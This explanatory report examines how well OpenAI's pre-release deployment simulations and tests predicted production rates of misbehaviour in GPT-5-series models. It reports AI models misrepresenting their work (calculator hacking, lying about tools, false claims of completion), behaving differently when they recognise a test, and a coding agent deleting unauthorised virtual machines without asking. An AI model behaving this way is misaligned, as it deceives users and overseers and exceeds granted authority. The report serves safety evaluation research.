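# Validating forecasts from pre-deployment AI tests against observed behaviour and harm

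## What is forecast before release, and what it can be checked against

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff test it by giving it questions or tasks, labelling the replies and counting the bad ones. The counts inform the decision to release, which rests on a forecast even when nobody writes one down. The forecast might be that the model will seldom help a user plan a crime, that it will do so less often than its predecessor, or that it will cause little harm. Validating the forecast means comparing it with what happens after release.

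In this field, "model" can mean either an AI model, which is the system a company tests and releases, or a forecasting model, which turns test results into a prediction. A forecasting model can be a simulation, a set of equations, or a simple rule such as "the same rate as the last release", which serves as a baseline that more elaborate forecasts should beat. A forecast can be accurate even if the AI model behaves badly. Suppose one AI model misbehaves in 1,000 of every 100,000 replies and its developer predicted 1,000, while another misbehaves in 1 of every 100,000 and its developer predicted 50. The first AI model is far more dangerous, but its developer predicted its behaviour more accurately.

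### From a test score to a harm

A test result is separated from harm by two stages, first the rate of misbehaviour in use and then incidents. One example of misbehaviour is "violent wrongdoing", a category of bad replies tracked by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives a test score and a later rate in use for four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The test, which OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, consists of real user prompts that had already drawn bad replies from earlier AI models. GPT-5.1 answered 4.1% of them unsafely. After GPT-5.1 was released, an AI grader with fixed written instructions labelled 19.7 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies as violent wrongdoing, a figure called the production rate.

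An incident would be a user acting on such a reply, for instance by preparing an assault, and the harm would be any resulting injury. The graders read only replies, so the published figures cover the production rate but not incidents or harm.

Each arrow in the chain is an inference of its own. The figures for violent wrongdoing show how the first one can fail:

| AI model | Unsafe replies in the test | Production rate per 100,000 replies | Test rate divided by production rate |
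|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.8% | 35.2 | 51 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.1% | 19.7 | 208 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 24.9 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182 |

On violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 had the best test score of the four releases and the worst rate in production. The ratio of test score to production rate varies fourfold, so a developer could not calculate the production rate by dividing the test score by a constant. Violent wrongdoing is an unfavourable example. Across nine categories and three successive changes of release, the test scores gave the right direction of change in 16 of 27 cases, somewhat better than chance. OpenAI also chose these prompts because they were hard, and hard prompts are a reasonable way to find weaknesses.

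Prompts picked because they caused trouble are a poor tool for estimating how often a model will fail, because they are not a random sample. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that a score supports an inference about expected errors only together with assumptions that connect the two, and that the standard inference in machine learning applies to cases drawn at random. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) partly corrects for this by multiplying the failure rate in each category by the share of real requests that fall into it. If an AI model fails on 1% of requests in a category, users will meet 100 failures per 100,000 requests when that category makes up a tenth of all traffic, but only 1 when it makes up a thousandth.

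Even with the right mix of prompts, a forecast can be wrong because an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The forecast may then overstate or understate how badly the model will behave in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six AI models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests.

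The second arrow, from misbehaviour to incident, depends partly on how people respond to a model's output. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses misinformation as an example. A grader can judge from the text alone whether a statement is false, but finding out whether readers believe it requires experiments with people, and finding out whether it spreads requires studying the platforms where they share it. A low rate of false statements is therefore little guide to how many people end up misled. Problems can also arise when the output is correct. The paper describes computer code that works as written but that users often misunderstand and misapply, so a model can pass a test of whether its code runs and the code can still cause problems in use.

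The harm an incident does depends on factors outside the AI model, such as whether the intended victim gets a warning or whether the company notices the pattern and acts. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write in *Singapore Consensus* that the risk from a worrying behaviour depends partly on whether a company's staff can bring it to senior leadership and get it fixed. Some harms come to light only through reports from the field. Weidinger and colleagues cite the American database of adverse events after vaccination, which helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines and led to changed dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

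Errors multiply along the chain. Suppose an AI system gives 50 million replies a week, 20 in every 100,000 are bad, one in every 1,000 bad replies leads to an incident, and one in five incidents causes an injury. These invented numbers give 10,000 bad replies, 10 incidents and 2 injuries a week. If each of the three rates is really three times as high, the true number of injuries is 54. But if one rate is three times too high and another three times too low, the total is still right, and someone who checked only the total would miss both errors. Forecasting models that carry numbers through to harm in this way are called risk models, and they need evidence at every link.

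### What it means to check a forecast

*Validation* is the check that a forecasting model's output agrees with the part of the world it describes, closely enough for a particular use. Williams and colleagues reconstructed a forecast of the rate of hateful replies from GPT-5.1 using deployment simulation, a method in which an unreleased AI model writes new replies to real past conversations. The forecast was 20.2 per 100,000, and the production rate was 38.0. That forecast would have been good enough for a developer whose limit was 100 per 100,000, but a developer relying on it with a limit of 25 would have approved an AI model that exceeded the limit.

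*Verification* checks whether the forecasters built and ran their forecasting model as specified, regardless of whether it matches the world. Williams and colleagues found an error of this kind in their own registered figures. They had entered GPT-5.2's production rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. They meant to use that rate as the baseline for judging the new forecast for GPT-5.4, and the error made the baseline look worse than it was. They could find the error by comparing the figure with the correct entry, without knowing how GPT-5.4 had behaved.

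Engineers also apply the terms "validation" and "verification" to the AI system itself. Song and colleagues define validation as ensuring that a system meets the needs of its users, its developer or society, and verification as giving grounds for believing that it meets its specification. A developer can do both thoroughly and still have no evidence about how good its forecasts are.

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated with other samples, graders or runs. If two graders read the same 10,000 replies and one flags 20 while the other flags 21, the measurement is reliable across those graders. If the second flags 60, whether a forecast seems to succeed may depend on who did the grading. OpenAI's graders changed after it first published test scores for GPT-5, so Williams and colleagues had to recompute those scores before comparing them with later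 ones.

A reliable test, one that reproduces the same score every time, can still leave out much of what it should cover (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). *External validity* is the degree to which a test result holds in real use. On extremist content, all four AI models in the GPT-5 series scored 0.0% unsafe on Challenging Prompts, while their production rates were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000. The scores were roughly right in indicating low production rates, but nobody could have predicted from them that the rate would rise more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

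A convenient measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome is the *factor error*, which is forecast divided by observed, or observed divided by forecast, whichever is larger. A perfect forecast has a factor error of 1. The largest miss that Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the AI model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and counted 35.2, a factor error of 21. The factor error would be the same if those two numbers were swapped, so anyone using it for a safety decision also needs to know whether the forecast was too high or too low. Ratios suit rare events better than differences do, because the difference can look negligible even when the forecast is off by a large factor. In this case it is about three hundredths of a percentage point.

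### Four things a forecast can get right

A developer may claim to have predicted which kinds of failure would appear, whether a known failure would become more or less common, which of two AI models would be worse, or how often a failure would actually occur. The GPT-5 figures suggest that a forecaster can be good at one of these without being good at another, although people tend to treat them as levels of a single skill.

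Knowing that a kind of failure exists does not show how often it will occur. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit on simulated replies from that AI model and concluded that the audit would have caught the behaviour before release. By the time of GPT-5.4 the behaviour was already on their list of known failures, but their forecast of its rate was too low by a factor of 21. Adversarial auditing, in which AI agents deliberately look for bad behaviour, has a similar limit. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the company's methods, OpenAI has acknowledged that the findings depend on the auditors' techniques and resources and do not show how often a problem arises in real work.

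Test scores can predict the direction of every change between releases and still rank the models wrongly. On hateful content, the Challenging Prompts scores rose, fell and rose again over three changes of release, as the production rates did. But the sizes of the changes were wrong, so the scores put the first and last models in the wrong order. GPT-5.4, the last, failed on 5.7% of the prompts, about half the 11.7% for GPT-5, the first. In use, GPT-5.4 produced hateful replies more than three times as often, at 39.0 per 100,000 against 11.4.

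Ranking AI models also requires deciding how much each kind of harmful reply matters, which no measurement can settle. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the production rate of hateful replies fell from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000, while the rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7. A forecaster who predicted both changes correctly would still have to make that decision before saying which model was worse.

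Ranking models within a single category is easier, and even weak data can help. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private logs with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, they still picked the better of two AI models in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. The rates they estimated from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44. That error may be acceptable for choosing between two models, but not for promising that a failure rate will stay below a stated limit, unless the forecast is well below that limit.

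The actual rate is the hardest target to forecast. Williams and colleagues remark that a forecaster who gets rates right will also get the direction of change right, but this is true only when the errors are smaller than the changes. For disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.4, they forecast 92.1 per 100,000 and observed 110.2. This error, a factor of 1.2, was one of their better results, but they got the direction wrong. They predicted a fall because their simulated rate for the previous release was 100.3, while the production rate rose from 88.7. For hateful replies from GPT-5.1, their forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 but got the direction right because the true change was more than threefold.

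### How the question arose

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, written by Alan Chan for the Centre for the Governance of AI in April 2024, is an early and explicit proposal to grade forecasts rather than AI models. Because users will put an AI model into far more situations than any tester can, Chan proposes a "prediction evaluation". A developer gives a regulator its test results. The regulator then writes further tests and describes them in detail, but does not let the developer run them. The developer must predict whether the AI model will succeed at each test, and the regulator runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions. A developer whose yes-or-no predictions are little better than chance has shown that it does not know how its own results generalise, and the regulator might ask for more testing or withhold approval.

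Chan acknowledges several weaknesses. It might be simpler to run the extra tests without asking for predictions. Perhaps nobody can predict such results well, in which case the exercise would not distinguish one developer from another. A regulator who penalised underestimates of danger more heavily, which seems sensible, would encourage developers to overestimate it. The design is also limited because it checks predictions only against more test results. A developer could predict those results perfectly and still be wrong about real use, if both sets of tests differ from it in the same way.

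In April 2025, more than a hundred researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. In the resulting document, Song and colleagues call assessing and forecasting AI's effects on society a central but very hard goal of risk assessment. They ask for research that draws on usage data, trends and risk modelling, and for forecasters to revise their predictions as field tests and usage data come in. They also judge that existing measurements often have weak external validity. In the same year, Weidinger and colleagues called for developers to compare test results with monitoring after release and use the comparison to correct the tests.

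The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be in practice. It attributes the gap to tests that don't measure what their makers claim, the weak link between benchmark scores and behaviour in use, and the impossibility of anticipating every kind of failure. In one of its examples, AI models that researchers had trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another, from medicine, AI models with strong scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a study of more than 300,000 real interactions.

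Both examples show that a gap exists, but neither gives a developer a way to predict its size for the next release. Williams and colleagues, who cite Chan's proposal, worked on this problem later in 2026. They changed the target of the forecast from a second set of tests to the replies that ChatGPT's users actually received.

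## Replaying real conversations to predict how often an AI model will misbehave

A company that already runs a popular AI model has a large store of real conversations with it. The company can have an unreleased model write the next reply in a random sample of those conversations, then use the share of bad replies to forecast the share after release. The forecast is already a rate, so nobody has to convert a test score into one. OpenAI announced this method, deployment simulation, in June 2026, after working on the idea for some time. Williams and colleagues took most of their categories of dishonest behaviour from a post that three of them had published in December 2025, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*.

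### How the method works

Call the AI model now in use Y and the unreleased one X. The developer then goes through five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of messages that users sent to Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and discard whatever followed.
2. Have X write the next reply to each one, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
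4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's written instructions for every kind, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders with the same instructions on X's real replies, and compare the two rates.

The instructions have to stay the same between the fourth and fifth steps. If the developer rewrote them, the new wording might be why the forecast matched the outcome or missed it.

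Williams and colleagues write r(X→Y) for the share of bad replies when X answers conversations taken from Y's users, and r(X) for the share when X answers its own users after release. The arrow runs from the AI model that writes the reply to the one whose users supplied the conversation. The forecast for GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2, is therefore r(5.4→5.2), with a separate value for each kind of misbehaviour. Both quantities are averages:

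- r(X) is the average, over conversations with X, of the chance that X's live reply is bad.
- r(X→Y) is the average, over conversations with Y, of the chance that X's simulated reply is bad.

The forecast and the production rate will be equal if X behaves in the simulator as it does in the live product, and if conversations with Y are as likely to provoke a bad reply as conversations with X will be. Suppose X gives a hateful reply in one of every 1,000 political arguments and never elsewhere. If political arguments make up 2% of the conversations with Y, the forecast is 2 per 100,000 conversations. If X comes out just before an election and the share of political arguments rises to 6%, the production rate will be 6 per 100,000, even though X behaves exactly as it did in the simulator.

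The main simplification is that X writes only one reply per conversation. The earlier replies come from Y, whereas in real use X would have written them and the user would have reacted to them. A failure that builds up over many turns could therefore be rarer in the simulation than in use. One such failure may be "emotional reliance", in which an AI model encourages a user to depend on it in a harmful way. Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 such replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and observed 32.1. Simulating only one reply could explain this gap, but so could other flaws in the simulator, and simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in their preliminary experiments.

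### What OpenAI tested

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others. GPT-5 had no predecessor in the series, so the study has forecasts only for the other three.

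Each set has 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as hateful replies, help with crimes, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing a tool's result, falsely claiming to have finished a task, or promising to keep working in the background. For these nine, the grader, a version of GPT-5, also reads the AI model's chain of reasoning, because a category such as "fabricated facts" covers only cases where the reasoning shows that the AI model had grounds to doubt what it then stated as true. If later AI models reason less legibly, the same grader will find fewer cases even if the behaviour is just as common.

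The conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its products. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. They filtered the forecast and outcome data in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but a good match is no evidence about the traffic they left out.

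The researchers reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the production rates already existed. For GPT-5.4, they improved the simulator after the release but finalized the forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so those forecasts were outcome-blinded.

### Predicting which failures will become more common

Nine categories also have a score on Challenging Prompts, the older test made of prompts that had previously drawn bad replies. Across three changes from one release to the next, that gives 27 cases for comparing how well the two methods predict whether a production rate will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues emphasize the cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Subtracting those from the total gives the result for the smaller changes.

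| Size of change in production rate | Deployment simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5 | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

On small changes, both methods did little better than chance, which is tolerable because few decisions depend on whether a rate rises or falls by a tenth. Deployment simulation had an advantage only on large changes, and only in two categories. The methods' results differed in just five of the 13 cases. Three of these were about extremist content, where the Challenging Prompts score stayed at 0.0% throughout and Williams and colleagues counted "no change" as a wrong answer. The other two were about violent wrongdoing. Both methods were right in seven of the remaining eight cases and wrong in the other.

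Counting a tie as a miss is reasonable, because a test that stays at zero gives no warning. But five cases in two categories are weak evidence for a general claim. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the older test, because OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 system card, the safety document released with the model, that the test's error rates do not represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues still consider the test a strong baseline, since its prompts at least come from real users.

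The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, a news summary of the work, introduces the 20 categories and then reports that the simulation was 92% accurate on significant shifts, without explaining that this figure is 12 of 13, from the nine categories that both methods cover. Across all 20 categories, accuracy on the large changes was 84%.

### Predicting the rates themselves

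The 20 categories and three releases give 60 forecast rates to compare with production rates. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and production rates is 0.91, where 1 would mean that they lie on a straight line. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the correlation would be 1 even if every forecast were exactly three times too low. The rates also vary widely between categories, from 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, so anyone who knew roughly which failures are common and which are rare would get a high correlation.

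OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports a median factor error of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. A rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 7 or 15. This is accurate enough to tell a rare failure from a common one, but less useful for judging whether a failure has become more common, because Williams and colleagues already call a change by a factor of 1.5 large.

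For GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 forecasts in the tables of Williams and colleagues came within a factor of 1.5. The nine others were all too low:

| Category | Forecast per 100,000 | Observed per 100,000 | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Claims of real-world experience | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
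| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |

Some of these forecasts rest on very few flagged replies. A forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 amounts to two or three in a sample of 200,000, so one more or fewer would change it considerably. But sampling noise would push forecasts up as often as down, and nine misses in the same direction suggest a shared cause. A developer who treated the forecasts as unbiased would have released GPT-5.4 expecting less misbehaviour in all nine categories than users encountered. Williams and colleagues suspect a fixed bias in the simulator, which they say hurts the forecasts most where the true rate has barely changed. Such a bias would help explain why, in their registered tests, the simulation did not beat simply assuming that every rate would stay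 the same.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because the simulator is unlike the live product, or because people hold different conversations with the new AI model. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, which gives r(5.4→5.4). Here the AI model and the conversations are those of the real product, so any gap between r(5.4→5.4) and the production rate r(5.4) must come from the simulator, apart from sampling noise. The gap between r(5.4→5.2) and r(5.4→5.4) has the opposite character. The simulator and the AI model are the same in both, and only the source of the conversations differs. Multiplied together, the two ratios give the whole error:

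r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

These two errors can cancel each other out, as can the errors in the chain from replies to injuries, so the same method may produce one forecast that is right by luck and another that is badly wrong.

For GPT-5.4, the simulator caused most of the largest forecasting errors. If it had reproduced the live product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues had not expected this, and it is encouraging for the method because a company can fix its own simulator but cannot control what its users will talk about. They think the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a difference they have since removed.

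Calculator hacking, in which the AI model passes off arithmetic as a web search, shows how much of the forecast error could come from the simulator. In GPT-5.1 it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study, but by GPT-5.2 it had fallen to 11.0 per 100,000. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7, but the rate tripled from its GPT-5.2 level. If the change in conversations can account for a factor of 2.5 at most, the simulator must have been wrong by a factor of at least eight. It does not seem to have handled tools badly in general, because its forecast for "lying about tools", another failure that depends on them, was 198.2 against 206.8 observed. A simulator can evidently be accurate for one failure and far off for a similar one, and the average error does not show which forecasts are accurate.

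The only evidence that the third step works is that the audit found the same behaviour in simulated GPT-5.1 replies. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in these releases, and they call the evidence limited because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. An audit will also miss failures too rare to occur in its sample.

The finding that the simulator matters more than the conversations rests on GPT-5.4 alone, and the figures for GPT-5.2 suggest the opposite. Using GPT-5.1's conversations, Williams and colleagues forecast 37.8 sexual replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and observed 88.7. When they later simulated GPT-5.2 again as a baseline for GPT-5.4, they got 100.3. For violent wrongdoing, the forecast was 6.2, the later simulation gave 26.2, and the production rate was 24.9. The later simulations appear to use GPT-5.2's own conversations. If so, and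 if the simulator was otherwise the same, changing the conversations raised the simulated rate by a factor of 2.7 for sexual replies and 4.2 for violent wrongdoing, a larger effect than it had on any of the GPT-5.4 results.

Using more recent conversations might reduce this part of the error. Williams and colleagues sampled from most of the period in which the previous AI model was in use, hoping for broad coverage. They later found that, for the typical category, the weekly production rate varied more during a single release than between one release and the next. They now lean towards using only the latest weeks. But OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT's standing instructions during those months, so the weekly variation may not all come from users.

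Choosing different weeks of conversations to replay would not help with a product that does something new. If the next AI model can book travel or control a phone, people will ask it for things that appear in no earlier conversation. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would still work after such a change.

### Using same-model replay before release

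The developer can replay GPT-5.4 on its own traffic only after release, but can replay the previous AI model on its own traffic at any time. Replaying the previous model tests the simulator against rates the developer already has. The developer can also use the results to correct GPT-5.4's simulated rates. If the simulator distorts both AI models in the same way, the ratio between their simulated rates should be right even when the rates are wrong.

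The correction works for harassment. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 produced 37.6 harassing replies per 100,000 and GPT-5.4 produced 36.5, a drop of 3%. GPT-5.2's rate in production was 56.0, so the simulation underestimated it by about a third. Lowering 56.0 by 3% gives a corrected forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. For non-violent wrongdoing, the correction makes the forecast worse, moving it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the observed rate was 11.4. Across the nine categories with the necessary figures, the correction improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged. The simulation evidently did not distort the two models' rates equally.

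OpenAI has nevertheless moved towards comparing simulations with each other. The GPT-5.6 system card compares a simulation of that model with one of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI says avoids some of the distortion. OpenAI forecasts that GPT-5.6 will make about 30% fewer false claims to have completed work and show 10% less concealed uncertainty. The evidence for individual changes is modest because OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of comparisons. About one in ten comparisons would therefore look significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

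The same card reports a new test of the simulator, in which OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and several individual errors were too large to be noise. The simulation of GPT-5.6 contained no calculator hacking. An earlier simulator had almost entirely missed that behaviour in GPT-5.4, so this result is reassuring only if the repaired simulator can reproduce calculator hacking in an AI model known to do it.

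### Coding agents and simulated tools

A chat reply depends mostly on the text of the conversation. The actions of a coding agent, an AI model that works on software by running commands and editing files, also depend on the state of a computer, and a single task may involve hundreds of tool calls. The developer can rarely restore every file and network service for a replay. Running the unreleased model on live systems might cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

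Williams and colleagues have a second AI model stand in for the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would plausibly have given. They supply it with four aids:

- the record of the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical response;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it can actually run commands that need no outside connection;
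- a searchable collection of past commands and responses from other sessions;
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything.

They tested it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. An AI judge saw the real and simulated versions of the last part of a session, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid also helped when used alone.

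Even if a judge cannot tell the real and simulated versions apart, the agent may misbehave more often in one than in the other. A simulated tool response can be plausible but wrong, and can lead the agent to do things it would not otherwise have done. Williams and colleagues had also spent eight rounds tuning the simulator and the judge's instructions against each other, so the score applies only to that pairing of simulator and judge. Replaying a model on its own past sessions is the more relevant check. When they did this with GPT-5.4 on coding sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, which OpenAI described as "just about, within error bars".

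OpenAI has also published slightly lower scores. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it reports that the judge picked the real session 52.5% of the time, so it picked the simulated one 47.5% of the time. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 itself as the judge, and it picked the simulated session 42% of the time. Either the simulator has become less convincing or the judge has become better at telling the sessions apart, but the percentages cannot show which.

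The GPT-5.6 card contains a forecast for coding agents that seems to have come true. In simulation, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' actual use. In one real case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, shut down what was running on them and removed working files, possibly including unsaved work. OpenAI considers such behaviour rare in absolute terms.

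This forecast was easier than those for ChatGPT. Some of the sessions OpenAI replayed came from employees already using a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6, so the model being forecast had written some of the original responses. OpenAI's employees are also unusual users, and OpenAI treats the result more as a signal about its internal use than as a measure of safety for customers.

### Public conversations as a substitute

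Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private logs, so an outside auditor who wants to use the method needs another source of conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to release their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations, and the graders assessed the replies as before.

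Predictions from conversations that were two or three years old were off from the production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. That is a surprisingly small loss of accuracy given the conversations' age. An outside auditor would also lack the AI models' private chains of reasoning, so Williams and colleagues hid these from the grader in another run. The average error on the honesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

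*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post by two members of the same team, gives 3.6 and 4.0 for that comparison. Its figures differ from the paper's because it covers five AI models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3 to the paper's three, and uses 19 categories. The paper's figures are the right ones for the three later releases.

Few of the sampled WildChat conversations resemble the long tasks with tools that people now give to AI models. About two thirds contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist of only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll picked out six categories tied to such tasks, including calculator hacking, lying about tools and false claims of completed work, and found errors about 37 times larger there than in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for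 all eight honesty categories, which include these six. A factor error is never below 1, so if the eight average 3.6, the six can average at most 4.5. They must have calculated the two figures differently, and a few extreme ratios may dominate the larger one. A separate measure that allows for sampling noise was also significantly worse for the six, so the weakness is probably real, though its size is unclear.

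One exception is that WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although they date from long before that behaviour existed. The behaviour came from the new AI model, and ordinary questions were enough to trigger it.

Public conversations can also be used to compare AI models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates long scenarios designed to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. The two methods ranked the two models in the same order in 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

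Sheahan and Carroll do not know why the test on everyday chats agrees with Petri. Everyday chats may reveal how an AI model will behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults, such as invented facts and clumsy refusals, that would turn up in any set of prompts. They also concede that a judge made by OpenAI might score OpenAI's AI models too favourably, although an older OpenAI judge ranked the models in almost the same order. The agreement is between two tests, and checking either against real use would require the other companies' rates of misbehaviour in production. Williams and colleagues have asked other laboratories to measure how well public conversations predict the behaviour of their own AI models.

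### Keeping the forecasts checkable

OpenAI now includes forecasts from deployment simulation in its system cards. For GPT-5.5, it estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would be flagged as potential harassment. This figure counts replies before ChatGPT's other safeguards can block them, so OpenAI expected the rate among users to be lower. It called the method experimental and its biases sometimes significant, after a replay of GPT-5.4 on its own traffic did not reproduce the known rates. It also suspected that its software for removing personal details from conversations was causing replies to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts, perhaps more often for one AI model than for the other.

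An advantage of real conversations is that they rarely look like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests and 5.4% of real ones. This advantage may not last for agents. In a later post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI warns that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that a situation is artificial even when the task is real, and that AI models are getting better at detecting this. The company concludes that it must keep improving the simulator and checking that the results predict behaviour in live use.

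By the time GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI had changed its simulation software so much that it considered a fair comparison between its GPT-5.5 forecasts and the later production rates infeasible. It promised to prioritise such comparisons in future system cards. The changes presumably affected how OpenAI selects or grades replies, so that the forecasts and production rates no longer measure the same thing. A better simulator alone should not prevent anyone from checking an old forecast.

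## Measuring what happened and scoring the forecast

Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it also hides any mistake the grader makes both times. If a grader wrongly labels quotations from hateful speeches as hate, it will flag history homework that quotes them, both in the simulation and after release. The forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too high.

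Williams and colleagues define their rates by the grader's output, so they tested a forecast of how often the grader would flag a reply. They reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, and they acknowledge that these may be imperfect. Their test doesn't measure how close the flagged rate is to the true rate, which matters more for rarer behaviours.

### How a good grader can get a rare behaviour wrong

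A grader can miss bad replies, and it can flag good ones. Write θ for the true share of bad replies, r for the share of bad replies that the grader catches (its sensitivity), and f for the share of good replies that it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate). Then:

flagged rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to check daily measurements at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. Pinterest uses an AI grader to label a sample of content and estimates what share of views went to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of its flags are false.

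Most of the behaviours in OpenAI's study are rarer than that. Suppose that 20 of every 100,000 replies are bad and the grader catches 18 of them:

| Good replies wrongly flagged | Total flags per 100,000 | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 19 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 118 | 85% |

Missed replies distort a comparison less than false alarms do. A grader that misses half of the bad replies halves both the forecast and the measured outcome, so the factor error stays the same. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) relies on this reasoning. Its AI judge raised few false alarms but missed many of the replies it was meant to flag. The paper concludes that comparisons between groups are still roughly right, but that the overall figure should be read as "at least 10.91%". This reasoning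 holds only if the judge misses the same share of replies in every group.

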